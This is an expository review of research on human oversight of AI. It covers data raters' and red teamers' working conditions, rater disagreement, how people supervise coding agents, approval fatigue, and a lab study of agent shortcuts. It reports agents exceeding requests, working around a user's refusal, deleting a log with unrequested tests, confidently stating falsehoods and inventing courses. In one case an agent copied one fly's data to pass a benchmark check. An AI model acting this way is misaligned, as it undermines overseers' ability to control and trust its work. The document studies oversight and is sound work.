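Recent studies of people who rate chatbot answers describe similar pressures, plus time pressure. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, is based on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them between April and July 2025. Many worked on Google products through contractors. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay for such time.

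About 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. A worker at the contractor Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video for rule violations when the video might last three hours. Extra time was unpaid, so a rater who took ten minutes on a five-minute task would halve her hourly wage, from the $14 that two Telus workers reported to $7.

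A third of workers frequently skipped tasks or passed them on because they lacked time. These tasks were presumably longer or harder than average, so the finished data may contain too few difficult cases. Google's contractors had also encouraged raters to skip answers that required expertise they lacked. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google changed this policy in late 2024 and encouraged raters to judge the parts they understood. A rater who doesn't know chemistry might then rate a chemistry answer without checking whether the chemistry is correct.

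The survey spread through social media and worker networks, so it probably attracted people with grievances. Some of its headline figures also need careful reading. For example, it reports that 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training, but this includes people who receive them about once a month. About 46% said it happened several times a week or more.

Pay varies widely between countries. Preliminary findings in *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) indicate that a large share of workers earned less than $10 in three months. One of them waited 39 days for a platform to release her money to PayPal. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, reports from interviews that specialists with doctorates can earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, while most interviewees earned A$6 a day or less. The top figure looks high, and ADM+S describes this specialist work as rare. One rater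 with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had recruited biology experts and then given them the same tasks as everyone else. Remarks like this are weak evidence of how experts write training data, which deserves its own fieldwork.

Some projects pay better. *InterMT* (2025), which presents a dataset of preferences about chatbot conversations, reports that 30 full-time annotators worked five days a week and earned between $8.56 and $10.23 an hour, more than twice Beijing's minimum wage. In India, the group Tattle paid contributors 1,200 rupees an hour (about $13.50), roughly ten times the industry rate. Most of those interviewed for *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) were satisfied with the pay but said the project's goals had motivated them more. Neither project compared its data with data from lower-paid people. Evidence on that comes from research on labelling in general,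 which *Counting on Consensus* (2026) reviews. It reports that strict time limits reduce performance and long sessions without breaks make judgements more variable, while bonuses for accuracy sometimes help.

Secrecy makes this harder to study. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) surveyed about 63 data workers and moderators, and describes strict confidentiality agreements and a fear of reprisals. That fear may be reasonable, since SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, cites media reports from September 2025 that raters of Google's AI at the contractor GlobalLogic lost their jobs after complaining about pay and conditions.

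Developers have also become less open about who their raters are. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) compares Anthropic's publications over time. In 2022 the company said it recruited US-based raters through Mechanical Turk and later the freelance site Upwork, and it reported their age, education and race (68% were white). For Claude 3 and Claude 4, it disclosed only that several data work platforms managed the workers and what kinds of tasks they did.

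### People who probe models for harmful outputs

Red teamers try to make a model produce something harmful so that its developer can fix the problem before release. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did this work, managed it or researched it. More than half had under a year's experience. At a large social media company, a team of four monitored comments written by a model. Each member had a list of keywords to watch, and their discussions did not go beyond the lists. When Ren and colleagues asked red teamers whom they were protecting, they gave vague answers, and few had used research on actual users.

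Managers could also restrict what the testers found. One outsourced tester's team got a model to invent entertaining reports of weather disasters. The managers first thought these might work as social media promotion, then became furious and ordered the team to stop attacking the model. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said, meaning the people who defend the system. A developer can only train a model to avoid harms that someone was allowed to look for and report.

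Payment rules may have a similar effect. A former worker on the US platform Outlier told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about tasks that gave raters two hours to "break" a model and paid them nothing if they failed. This rewards attacks already known to work and discourages raters from spending an hour on a new idea. If failed attempts also go unrecorded, the developer learns little about which attacks the model can resist.

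The work can be distressing. According to AFP (2025), people suing Scale AI, which owns Outlier, cited having to discuss suicide and poisoning with a chatbot. The company declined to comment on the cases but said that it warns workers about such topics and lets them stop a task at any time. A Telus worker in the US survey said that opting out of sensitive content can be difficult because there may be no other tasks available. In the same survey, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support.

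*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red teamers face a particular risk because they have to act as a malicious person would, whereas moderators mainly look at what others have made. It suggests borrowing protective habits from people such as actors and conflict photographers. The argument is plausible, but it does not establish how common lasting harm is. The worker accounts also do not show whether distress changes people's judgements. A distressed rater might become harsher, or stop reacting to material that would shock a user.

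### Raters who use AI themselves

Some of the text that developers buy as human writing comes from chatbots. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had paid online workers to write free-text answers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed answers written by a language model. Some cases probably went unnoticed, since the most experienced researchers reported more of them. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

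Six of the 44 researchers kept at least some of the suspect answers in their data without marking them. Of the 100 who had collected such text, 38 did so at least partly to train a model, so some models have probably been trained on other models' writing that researchers took to be human. The problem may be smaller for ratings, because clicking a button is quicker than consulting a chatbot. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey about AI use.

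Developers also deliberately bring models into the process by having them suggest labels for people to check. Munir and colleagues describe a broad shift towards this arrangement and warn that people tend to confirm plausible suggestions. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested this by planting four kinds of error in suggested labels. People corrected spelling errors most often, but still missed 18% of them. They spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 seconds on each of the rest. They may have sped up because they had learned the task rather than because they had grown careless, since accurate and inaccurate answers took the same average time, 55 seconds.

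### Why raters disagree

When two raters approve an answer and a third rejects it, the third may have made a mistake or may reasonably disagree. The right way to combine their votes depends on which it is.

Voting works well if disagreement comes from mistakes. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. Adding more raters raises that further.

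Now suppose that nobody is mistaken, and 60% of people consider a certain joke acceptable while 40% find it offensive. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it offensive 35.2% of the time, so the label depends heavily on which raters were chosen. Adding raters makes the label more stable, but only because the 40% are outvoted more consistently. The label also depends on whom the developer recruits, since a different population might divide the other way.

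Raters often disagree. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Raters gave the same answer different scores in about 85% of cases. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, which is hard to explain by random mistakes. But people within each group also disagreed widely, so recruiting equal numbers of men and women would not settle what the group thinks.

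The votes alone don't show whether a dissenting rater misread a post or holds a different view. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could come from one person's misreading. Asking that person to judge the post again later would help, because they would probably change a vote based on a misreading but not one based on conviction. Asking for reasons would also help, but many raters don't have time to give them.

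A developer can at least keep each rater's scores. The creators of HelpSteer2, a public set of ratings for training chatbots, first released only the average of five people's scores and later added the individual ones. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares this to a court that decides by majority but publishes the dissenting opinions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes another option, which is to fit separate reward models to groups of raters and train the chatbot so that the least satisfied group is as satisfied as possible. This can protect a minority, but someone has to decide which groups count. It could also protect a group whose members share only a misunderstanding of the instructions.

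### From working conditions to a trained model

Most fieldwork on raters examines how they produce labels but not how those labels affect a model, and most research on models takes the labels as given. To connect raters' working conditions to a model's behaviour, a researcher would have to vary one condition, train otherwise identical models on the resulting labels, and compare how the models behave.

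For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people in late 2022 to one of five screen layouts for judging whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. All five groups judged the same 3,000 tweets. People labelled 51.6% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen. The figure was 59.0% when they judged a whole batch for offensive language and then went through it again for hate speech, and 54.4% when they did this in the reverse order. Hate speech labels were also less common when that question came second, and Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the second round.

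They then trained a separate model on each group's labels. The models' accuracy on offensive language ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% on a shared test, and they made different predictions about some of the same tweets. For hate speech, however, the models agreed more than the groups' majority labels had. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was between 0.48 and 0.60 for the labels and between 0.75 and 0.84 for the models. Training seems to have reduced the differences between groups, so a distortion in the labels may not reach the model at full strength.

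Kern and colleagues used BERT, a small language model from 2018 that larger models have since replaced for many purposes. Developers now also use large models as annotators. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) gave seven of them the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs and found that the models were reliable but sensitive to task design. Replacing human annotators with models therefore does not remove the influence of whoever designs the task.

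Ali and colleagues studied how human ratings affect newer chatbots, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Models trained on every individual rating became less toxic than models trained on majority votes, by a margin of about 53%. But each answer had about three ratings, so the models trained on individual ratings had roughly three times as many training examples, which could explain part of the gain. The result is also about how the developer combined the ratings, not the conditions in which people produced them.

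Neither experiment varied pay, deadlines or exposure to disturbing material. Kern and colleagues paid their annotators by the hour, above the federal minimum wage, and gave each at most 50 tweets. The experiments therefore don't show how a five-minute limit on rating an essay changes a chatbot. A developer could find out by giving some raters five minutes and others ten for the same answers, then training a model on each set of ratings. Outside researchers would struggle to do this for a commercial chatbot, because they don't have its ratings or a record of how long each one took.

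## How people supervise AI agents in everyday work

People who use an AI agent have to judge a sequence of actions, some of which may change their files before they see the result, whereas raters usually judge one finished answer at a time. Most fieldwork on supervising agents is about software developers, who adopted them early. Software engineering makes up nearly half of the almost one million agent actions sampled in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

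Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's run. They identified four forms of oversight: control set beforehand, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that their questions helped to produce this division, so developers' daily work may be less orderly than these categories.

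### Four forms of oversight

People can supervise an agent by limiting what it can do before they give it a task. One developer kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file that explained the code to the agent, and considered it the most important thing to keep improving. Others never changed the default settings, and one did not choose the underlying model because another team had set up the agent.

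These limits cover only failures a developer has met or can imagine. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, reports that agents sometimes did more than people had asked, even within the workspace they were allowed to use. When a user refuses a request, the agent also looks for another way to reach the goal. That is useful if she only wanted to protect one file, but not if she objected to the goal itself.

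In joint planning, the developer and the agent agree on an approach before the agent writes any code. One developer would ask the agent why it thought a draft plan needed two classes (units of code). Another, when the plan kept missing what was wanted, wrote the central piece of code and gave it to the agent as an example to follow. Developers also split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately.

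It is hard to know how much detail an agent needs. One developer gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent might write a program for exactly that journey, when the developer wanted one that let the length of the break vary. The agent may pick a version without checking, where a colleague would probably ask which one she wanted. If the developer has to spell out everything, writing the code herself may be quicker.

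The developers in these interviews rarely monitored agents in real time, which means watching an agent while it works and stepping in if necessary. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning, and the others mostly glanced at it. The developers relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

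Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that people skipped monitoring because they had already divided the work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. The agent's written reasoning also did not reliably show what it was doing. One developer estimated that it was wrong about 10% of the time, and that it sounded just as confident then as when it was right.

Developers discussed reviewing the agent's code afterwards more than any other form of supervision. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. Review is slow because reading someone else's code takes longer than reading your own. A developer who only wanted to change a font size spent quite some time working out how the agent's code was organised. If a developer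 asks the agent to fix a mistake, it may alter other parts of the code, and the developer then has to review everything again.

### Four shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts the developers used to cope with all this reading. To see how each can fail, suppose a shop wants to take 10% off orders over £100, and the agent writes code that also discounts orders of exactly £100.

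Some developers check the agent's plan and assume the code follows it. One said what the agent did in between didn't matter. In the shop example, the plan might read "apply a 10% discount to large orders", which is correct however the agent understood "over £100". Checking the plan works only if the plan is detailed enough to reveal a misunderstanding and the agent follows it.

People can also treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct. A software test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Here, tests with orders of £50 and £150 would both pass, and only a test with an order of exactly £100 would reveal the mistake. If the agent writes that test too, it may wrongly list a discount as the expected result, and the code would pass. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests.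 That could be true, but writing tests that cover everything a shop needs might take as long as reading the code.

Developers skim when there is too much code to read. One looked at the name, inputs and output of each new function and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. This check would miss the shop's mistake, which is a single character inside a function with a sensible name. Another developer had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the program, which can reveal a missing component but not a wrong comparison.

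Developers tend to trust an agent's work when they lack the expertise to check it. When an agent used an unfamiliar software library, one developer felt they had little choice but to believe it. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Reading every line does not guarantee a proper review, because the reader also has to be able to recognise a mistake.

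One developer gave the same instructions to two agents and felt more confident when the results agreed. This is a reasonable defence against random errors, but a weaker one against ambiguous instructions, which both agents may misinterpret in the same way.

The agent that wrote the code often also writes the plan, the tests and the summary of changes, so a single misunderstanding can affect all of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the code is correct than it seems. A test based on something outside the agent's work, such as last month's receipts, would be a better check than rereading the agent's summary.

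Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Their interviews describe how developers try to catch errors with little effort, but include no record of the errors that got through. They therefore don't measure q, the share of errors caught in the earlier formula for reviewed decisions, and cannot show which shortcuts are safe enough to keep.

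### Developers who keep control

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) found that professional developers planned the work and supervised the AI agent closely instead of "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI system and accepting what it writes without careful review. The researchers watched 13 experienced developers for 45 minutes each, interviewed them and surveyed 99 others.

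Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change the agent made, mostly while working on familiar kinds of software. Two developers had written plans of about 70 steps with an agent's help, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at once. The median across the group was about two steps per instruction. Survey respondents reported changing the agent's code about half the time, and none thought that agents could replace human decisions.

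Three of the developers were working outside their field and did not necessarily read the code. They tried out the program and watched what the agent did, and two of them refused to let it install extra software packages. This is a form of control, but it is also close to the trust that Dhanorkar and colleagues describe in people who lack expertise.

The study's title is stronger than its sample can support. Huang and colleagues emailed 4,141 people active around AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, received 249 responses and analysed 99. The developers they observed knew researchers were watching and had to explain themselves aloud, which probably made them more careful.

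In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers at Microsoft try to resolve 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in software projects they had contributed to. None of the issues had a prepared solution. The developers worked in early 2025 with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Only three had used Cursor before.

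These developers followed the agent's work live after 84% of their instructions, whereas those Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did. But they had little else to do during the sessions. A researcher was on the call and had told them to think aloud and asked them to use the agent wherever possible. Some also avoided touching the code in case they interfered. One thought the agent had gone wrong but let it finish because they were "scared it will break something".

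Developers who watched the agent work seldom stopped it. They interrupted it after 11% of instructions, though more often when it took more than three actions in a row (39%, against 9% for shorter sequences). More often, they let it finish and then asked for improvements. When the agent had changed code, they read the changes 67% of the time. Watching did not prevent every problem, because an agent can act faster than a person can object. While one participant was reading a log, the agent ran new tests that nobody had requested, and the log disappeared.

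Developers were satisfied with the result on 16 of 29 issues, not counting four that they dropped for outside reasons. Those who gave the agent one piece of an issue at a time succeeded on 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who gave it the whole issue at once. Developers who wrote some code themselves also did better. This fits the case for joint planning, but Kumar and colleagues did not assign the strategies, and people may find it easier to divide up a problem they already understand. The developers also judged their own success, so a fix with an unnoticed mistake would count as a success.

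### Whether the studies conflict

The three studies cover different periods, models and kinds of work.

| Study | Period | Agents and models | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Early 2025 | Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Open issues, in sessions of about an hour |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | July–August 2025 | Whatever agents participants used at work | Mostly small tasks, described in interviews |
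| Huang and colleagues (observations) | August–October 2025 | Several coding agents, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5 | Participants' own tasks, for 45 minutes |

These differences explain much of the apparent conflict. A developer might read every line of code that a business depends on but barely look at a demo she will delete next week. Dhanorkar and colleagues found both behaviours in their interviews, and respondents to Huang and colleagues' survey made a similar exception for prototypes.

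The researchers also describe similar behaviour differently. Huang and colleagues list running tests among the ways developers stay in control, but Dhanorkar and colleagues list relying on test results among the shortcuts. A developer who runs the tests and moves on could fit either description, depending on how good the tests are.

The difference in real-time monitoring is harder to explain away. Four of the 13 people Huang and colleagues observed followed the agent's reasoning, a proportion between those found in the other two studies. People may watch when a researcher is present and do something else when they are alone. Recording developers on an ordinary day, without asking them to narrate, would help settle this.

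### Automatic approval and interruptions

A company that runs an agent can observe far more people than a researcher on a video call can, but only through what the software records. Anthropic studied how people used Claude Code, its coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could let Claude Code proceed without approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

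Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The rate nearly doubled, but the increase was only about four percentage points, and The Decoder, a news site, reported that experienced users did not intervene "much more often".

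Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving every action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company takes this as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". This is plausible, and it suggests that people who give agents more freedom have not all stopped paying attention. But several other explanations would also fit the figures.

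The share of users who approve automatically can rise because other users leave, even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose that 100 people start using Claude Code, of whom 20 always approve automatically and 80 always approve by hand. If 50 of the 80 get tired of the prompts and leave, automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50). Anthropic published its comparison on 18 February 2026 and included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time had averaged about five a day, weekends included, and may have differed from the average newcomer from the start.

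Automatic approval can also turn refusals at the approval prompt into later interruptions. Suppose an agent is about to do something the user would reject in 9 of every 100 turns. If she approves actions by hand, she might refuse 4 of these at the prompt and interrupt the other 5 later. If she switches to automatic approval, she might interrupt all 9, which would raise her interruption rate from 5% to 9% even though she objects just as often. She may also object later, after the agent has already changed something. Anthropic says that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve actions before the agent takes them.

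The interruption rate also depends on how much happens in a turn. If automatic approval leads people to give the agent longer jobs, they have more opportunities to interrupt each turn. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to provide missing technical context or corrections, 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had already received enough help. If the same proportions held among experienced users, they would interrupt to add context or corrections in about 3% of turns (32% of the 9% they interrupt). But Anthropic does not break the reasons down by experience, so it is unclear whether corrections became more common or people just grew less patient.

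Claude sorted these interruptions by reason and rated how complex each task was. Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying conversations for privacy reasons, but they checked the classifications against internal data where possible. This limit on checking seems to affect the rates of automatic approval and interruption less, since the software can record a setting or a key press directly.

Anthropic also used Claude to look for human involvement in actions by agents its customers had built. Claude detected a person's involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, so people may do the least checking on tasks with the most steps to check. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

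A better test of active monitoring would follow the same people as they switch to automatic approval. It would count refusals and interruptions together and record whether each interruption came before or after the damage.

### Approval fatigue

Some people switch to automatic approval because they are tired of being asked. Approval fatigue means paying less attention to what one approves after many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes it to Claude Code's permission prompts and reports that users accepted 93% of them. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives the figure as 97%.

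A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, as it is of automation bias, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore compares permission prompts with plans. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions, which suggests that the same people pay more attention to plans. But plans are easier to read than commands, and people can reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, so the rates would probably differ even if people paid equal attention to both.

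Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

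The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, although part of it could have another cause if the people who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired, so shorter sessions or regular breaks would leave most of the problem in place.

The testers had less to lose than someone working on her own code, so they may have been less careful. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for, so they may have focused more on finishing the task than on the prompts. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It used the experiment to justify making auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions, the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the finding reflects badly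 on a safeguard that had been Anthropic's default until then.

Users sometimes approve an agent's actions because the prompt is unclear, not because they are tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had not told the user enough; some reports involved both. For example, a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks like a routine installation. Approving it allows whatever is inside the file, and even a well-rested developer could easily click yes.

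People also get poor feedback. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, so she meets a dangerous one about every ten working days. If she catches 5% of them, careful reading helps about once in 200 working days, or roughly once a year. On all the other days, reading the prompts only slows her down.

Permission prompts can make things worse when they offer a quick way to stop them from appearing. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents a permission system called ConLeash and reports a user study in which 16 people were asked about their habits. Three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. In an ordinary interface, that click can give an agent unlimited use of a tool. ConLeash limits each permission to a boundary, such as one project's folder, so a careless click does less damage. Limiting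 permissions seems more realistic than expecting people to read prompts more carefully, though 16 people are too few to show how well it would work in general.

People also switch off permission prompts in advance. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In its February study, Anthropic suggested that the gradual rise in automatic approval reflected growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. The records show that users changed the setting but don't include their reasons.

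### Users who are not developers

Software developers have ways of checking an agent's work that most people lack. They can run tests, compare old and new versions of a file, and undo a change. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, studied 31 people who had never used an agent, though most of them used chatbots often. Each attempted two of three tasks while thinking aloud on a video call, with up to 20 minutes per task. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

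Participants used two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, both of which could control a web browser. OpenAI has since integrated Operator into ChatGPT Agent. The researchers chose simple tasks that they knew the agents could do, and participants generally completed them.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, and many people did not realise that something had failed. Operator sometimes froze without a message when a website blocked it. Some participants blamed the website or their computer's security settings, and one blamed their own ignorance. A developer might recognise a blocked connection, but these users could not tell whether to wait, help or start again.

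Operator had a "Take Over" button that let the user control the browser. During the slide task, it asked people to take over to sign in to Google Slides, but some thought it was asking them to make the slides. "You're throwing the job back at me," one complained. A control is of little use for oversight if people don't understand it, even if it works as designed. Other participants wanted a pause or stop button to keep an agent on track.

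The agents also worked in ways that participants could not follow. Manus made slides in HTML, the language of web pages, which surprised a participant who had expected an ordinary presentation. Another participant felt left out of the process when Operator wrote code to make slides. Both were in a similar position to the developer who had only just learned Go. They could judge the finished slides by looking at them, but not the unfamiliar steps that produced them.

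People caught factual errors more easily when they had some way to check. Manus recommended nonexistent courses to one participant, who noticed the error. Someone who had trusted the recommendations would have found out only when trying to enrol.

Participants still rated the agents generously, with average scores of about 70 to 91 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, depending on the task and the agent. Shome and colleagues think novelty may partly explain the high scores. Like the star ratings that Chen and colleagues collected, the scores also do not reflect failures that people did not notice.

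The study did not compare agents with chatbots or with doing the tasks by hand, and the results had no real consequences for participants. Someone booking a real holiday would have more reason to check the dates. They might also use the agent often enough to learn what a frozen screen means, so confusion in a first session does not show how they would supervise it after a month.

### Longer runs and several agents

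Nobody in these observations supervised an agent for much more than an hour. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) has the same limit, since its framework for supervising coding agents is based on observations of developers completing tasks within 40 minutes. It calls for studies that follow people for longer, because real projects often extend across several sessions.

Most Claude Code turns were also short, with a median of about 45 seconds in Anthropic's February study. But the longest turns were getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. By August 2026, Anthropic was describing customers such as the self-driving company Nuro, whose research agents worked overnight and returned finished code for review in the morning.

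Someone who is asleep cannot monitor an agent, so an overnight run depends on control set beforehand, joint planning and review afterwards. Monitoring seemed unnecessary to the developers in 2025 because they gave their agents small tasks and checked each result before continuing. Overnight runs undermine that arrangement. If an agent makes a wrong assumption in the first hour, it may do seven more hours of work based on that assumption before anyone looks.

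An agent may stop and ask a question when it is uncertain. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions help only with problems the agent can recognise, not with mistakes it makes confidently. Anthropic also acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

Many developers also run several agents at once. Of the 99 people whom Huang and colleagues surveyed, 31 mentioned doing so, often for different tasks. This limits how carefully they can review, because each additional agent leaves less time to check the others' work. Suppose each agent finishes a piece of work every 12 minutes and the developer needs four minutes to check it. Three agents keep her fully occupied. If she adds a fourth, she has to check less carefully or let finished work pile up.

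*ParallelPilot* (2026) presents a tool for developers who run several AI agents at once, based on interviews with 14 people. The tool helps developers plan which tasks can run side by side, keep a record of each, and decide which agent needs attention. In a controlled study with 16 participants, people who used the tool completed more tasks, ran more agents at once, and spent less effort keeping track of them.

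However, they did not feel more in control. The tool showed them when an agent needed their attention, but they did not always know how to steer the agent. Some also felt less familiar with the code they were reviewing, because the tool had taken over tracking they used to do themselves, which had helped them understand it.

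## Fieldwork in a biology laboratory: a right answer reached by a wrong method

A reviewer has little reason to look closely at an agent's work when the answer is correct. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes such a case at a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. The research institute Data & Society published the study in July 2026, and the fieldnotes it cites date from October to December 2025. The study gives the staff pseudonyms and does not identify the laboratory.

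The team turns pieces of research into tasks that agents can attempt repeatedly, such as running an analysis, drawing a plot or updating a file of results. It compares agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, across versions and prompts. The team sets the conditions, lets the agent finish without continuous supervision, and then examines the output and the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and actions.

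The team wants to know whether an agent can do a task in a way that scientists would accept as sound. Passi and Singh distinguish a method from an agent's "working". A method is an agreed procedure that lets other people trust, reproduce or dispute a result. The working is whatever the agent did to reach the goal, and it may include shortcuts that don't show in the result.

### One fly in place of the group

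One task used video of fruit flies filmed while an LED turned on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the flies' speeds with the light on and off. The laboratory's rule is to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the flies. This gives every fly equal weight, even if the software tracked some for longer.

The agent's figures fell within the benchmark's tolerance, so it passed. When the team reviewed its method, they found that it had skipped the calculation for each fly. Instead, it had in effect copied the data from one heavily labelled fly to stand for all the others. By chance, this fly's speeds were close to the group's average. Passi and Singh, after meeting the project's lead researcher, Ryo, recorded that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

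Five invented flies show what the shortcut loses:

| Fly | Speed, light off (mm/s) | Speed, light on (mm/s) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| B | 6 | 15 | +9 |
| C | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| D | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| E | 18 | 26 | +8 |
| Average of all five | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Fly C copied five times | 10 | 14 | +4 |

The last two rows are identical, so the shortcut would pass even with a tolerance of zero. But the flies respond very differently. B more than doubles its speed, A barely reacts and D slows down. With so much variation among only five flies, the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from about −1.8 to +9.8 mm/s, so a scientist could not rule out that the light has no effect. Five copies of fly C have no variation, so the same average change of +4 mm/s looks certain.

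Under the earlier formula for reviewed decisions, this run would count towards the system's accuracy, and a reviewer who rejected it would seem to have overruled good advice.

### An error of one video frame

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Ryo showed Passi and Singh how to check the data quickly by plotting the positions of the left and right front leg tips over time. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has already gone wrong.

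The agent then has to convert the positions into speeds, smooth them, and label the leg as on the ground below 20 mm/s and as moving above that. Without smoothing, measurement noise could make the labels flip back and forth. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, because a fly also moves its legs to groom itself. So the agent must match the speeds to a second file that records, frame by frame, when the fly was walking.

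An error of one frame can enter here because the programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one. If the agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label can shift by a frame, while the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. Passi and Singh present this as a known hazard and do not report a run in which it happened.

Suppose each step lasts ten frames, with the leg on the ground for six and in the air for four. If every label arrives one frame late, the labels for the first frame on the ground and the first in the air are wrong, which is two in ten. The left and right lines still alternate, because the error doesn't affect the positions. The leg still appears to spend 40% of its time in the air, so a summary figure would be correct. On a plot covering two seconds at 100 frames a second, the shift is one two-hundredth of the plot's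 width.

Passi and Singh use this example to explain real-time monitoring, although Ryo's team doesn't monitor agents live. The example is good evidence of what a supervisor might look for, but it doesn't show that she could notice it and step in while the agent was running.

### Between the goal and the result

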